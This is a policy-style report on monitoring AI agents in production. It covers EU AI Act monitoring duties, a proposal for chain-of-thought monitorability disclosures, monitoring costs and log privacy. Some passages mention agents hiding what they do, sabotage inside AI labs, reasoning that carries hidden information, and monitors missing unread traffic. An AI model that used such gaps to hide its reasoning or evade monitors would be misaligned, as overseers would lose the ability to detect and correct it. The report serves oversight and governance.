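The EU AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory as part of its demanding rules for systems it classes as high-risk. A table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the duties, and gives credit scoring, employment screening and critical infrastructure as examples of covered uses. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) describes the Act's post-market monitoring duties, which require providers to set up a monitoring system, collect and analyse data on performance after release, and use the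 findings to manage risks.

These duties will apply later than planned because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), it moved the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. FEDIL says the delay is meant to allow time to put standards, guidance and national authorities in place.

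The schedule for monitoring is still tight. The European Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring plans is due in September 2027, at most three months before the requirements for stand-alone systems apply. A company that waits for the guidance would have very little time to build a monitoring system, but one that starts now may have to change its system later. Gauci, writing before the delay, used NIST's findings to argue that the Act requires monitoring for which there are no agreed methods yet.

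The high-risk rules will probably increase demand for commercial products more than for tests of deception. The rules apply based on a system's purpose, so they likely cover an agent that assesses loans but probably not the shop's coding agent. They might also not cover an agent that writes training code inside an AI laboratory, where safety researchers most fear sabotage. A provider could also collect a lot of performance data without ever checking whether its agent hides what it does.

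### Proposed disclosures on monitorability

Davies and Bearman (2026) propose five indicators that AI developers would report with each major model as evidence about the reasoning itself. They published the proposal, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, in November through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, and updated an earlier version after OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

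| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Outside access | Terms on which approved outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check relevant details of the architecture |
| Naturalness | An average legibility score, from 0 for unintelligible to 4 for easy to follow |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the reasoning reflects what the model computed |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitoring system |
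| Uplift | How well monitors do with actions alone, reasoning alone and everything together |

The faithfulness tests would include giving the model hints, changing its reasoning to see whether it does worse, and paraphrasing its reasoning. If rewording a chain of thought without changing its apparent meaning makes the model do worse, the exact words may have carried hidden information. No single test catches every kind of unfaithful reasoning, so Davies and Bearman want results from all three.

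They limit access to raw reasoning to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies, because the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information and competitors could train their own models on it. Developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR under agreed terms, for a risk assessment in early 2026. Vendors of monitoring products are not on the list, but their customers could still benefit from the uplift figures, because the result for actions alone indicates how well a product without access to the reasoning might do.

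Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none of them reports all five indicators, but that each indicator is reported by at least one of them. They take this as evidence that full reporting is feasible. This evidence is weaker for faithfulness, because they also found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for it.

Publishing the indicators could embarrass a developer whose models were becoming harder to monitor. It could also reassure a company that its competitors were accepting the drawbacks of keeping reasoning readable. But OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline in monitorability, attracted a lot of criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure may not be enough.

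They mostly let developers choose the test, so that companies can adopt better methods and have less opportunity to game a fixed one. This makes it harder to compare companies, which a developer would need to do to check that its competitors were keeping up. They suggest reporting detection results on a shared set of threats, which would make comparison easier if developers also used similar monitors.

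The proposal also leaves out coverage, the share of traffic that the monitor reads. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad runs it reads, but reads only 90% of the traffic, catches about 86% of all bad runs if they are equally common in the unread traffic. METR estimated a gap of about this size in OpenAI's monitoring of Codex. A developer could therefore report an accurate detection rate that overstates its protection.

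### Storage, computing and reviewers' time

The volume of logs depends on how a company records them. An agent's software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If a run makes 200 model calls and grows steadily to 200,000 tokens, the average call contains 100,000 tokens. Saving every call in full stores 20 million tokens, 100 times the length of the trajectory. Saving only what is new at each step avoids most of this repetition, but the company must then be able to reconstruct what the agent saw.

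Companies that monitor in stages have reduced the amount of computing that monitoring requires. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach to cut the extra computing for its output classifiers from 23% to about 1%. They say most companies have not yet made the engineering investment it requires.

The cost of human review is harder to reduce. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its monitor blocks one in 1,000. If a person spends five minutes on each block, the company needs about 83 hours of review a day, or about ten full-time staff. If the developers deal with the blocks themselves, the company still loses that time, but it doesn't appear in the monitoring budget. Some reviews also need specialist knowledge. At the bank in Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a reviewer has to judge whether a decision about a client is defensible or discriminatory.

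They say that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and they want companies to choose based on risk instead. An agent that checks loan applications would then get much closer monitoring than one that summarises meetings. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it could miss an agent that is rated low-risk and finds a way to do something its owner didn't expect. Companies should therefore base an agent's risk rating on what it can access as well as on its assigned task.

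### The people in the record

An agent's trajectory also records information about the people it works for. A customer-service log may contain a user's medical details or bank account number. Removing names doesn't always protect users. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help someone identify a user. The law may also forbid a company from sharing logs that contain personal data without consent, even with researchers who want to study a failure.

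Monitoring an agent can also mean monitoring the employee who uses it. A coding agent's log shows what an engineer asked for, when they worked and which mistakes they needed help with. A security team needs to search such logs to trace a leak, but a manager could use them to judge how hard people work. If employees expect that, some may switch to AI tools on their personal accounts, which would leave the company with no record of the agent either. Rao and colleagues already list the use of personal accounts as a difficulty for companies trying to monitor AI use.

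Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared format for agent logs to include privacy protections from the start, covering what companies record, who can read it and how long they keep it. A company might run its monitor on every session but show people only the flagged ones and delete the rest after a few weeks. This would protect employees from casual inspection, but investigators could no longer search the deleted sessions for misconduct the monitor missed.
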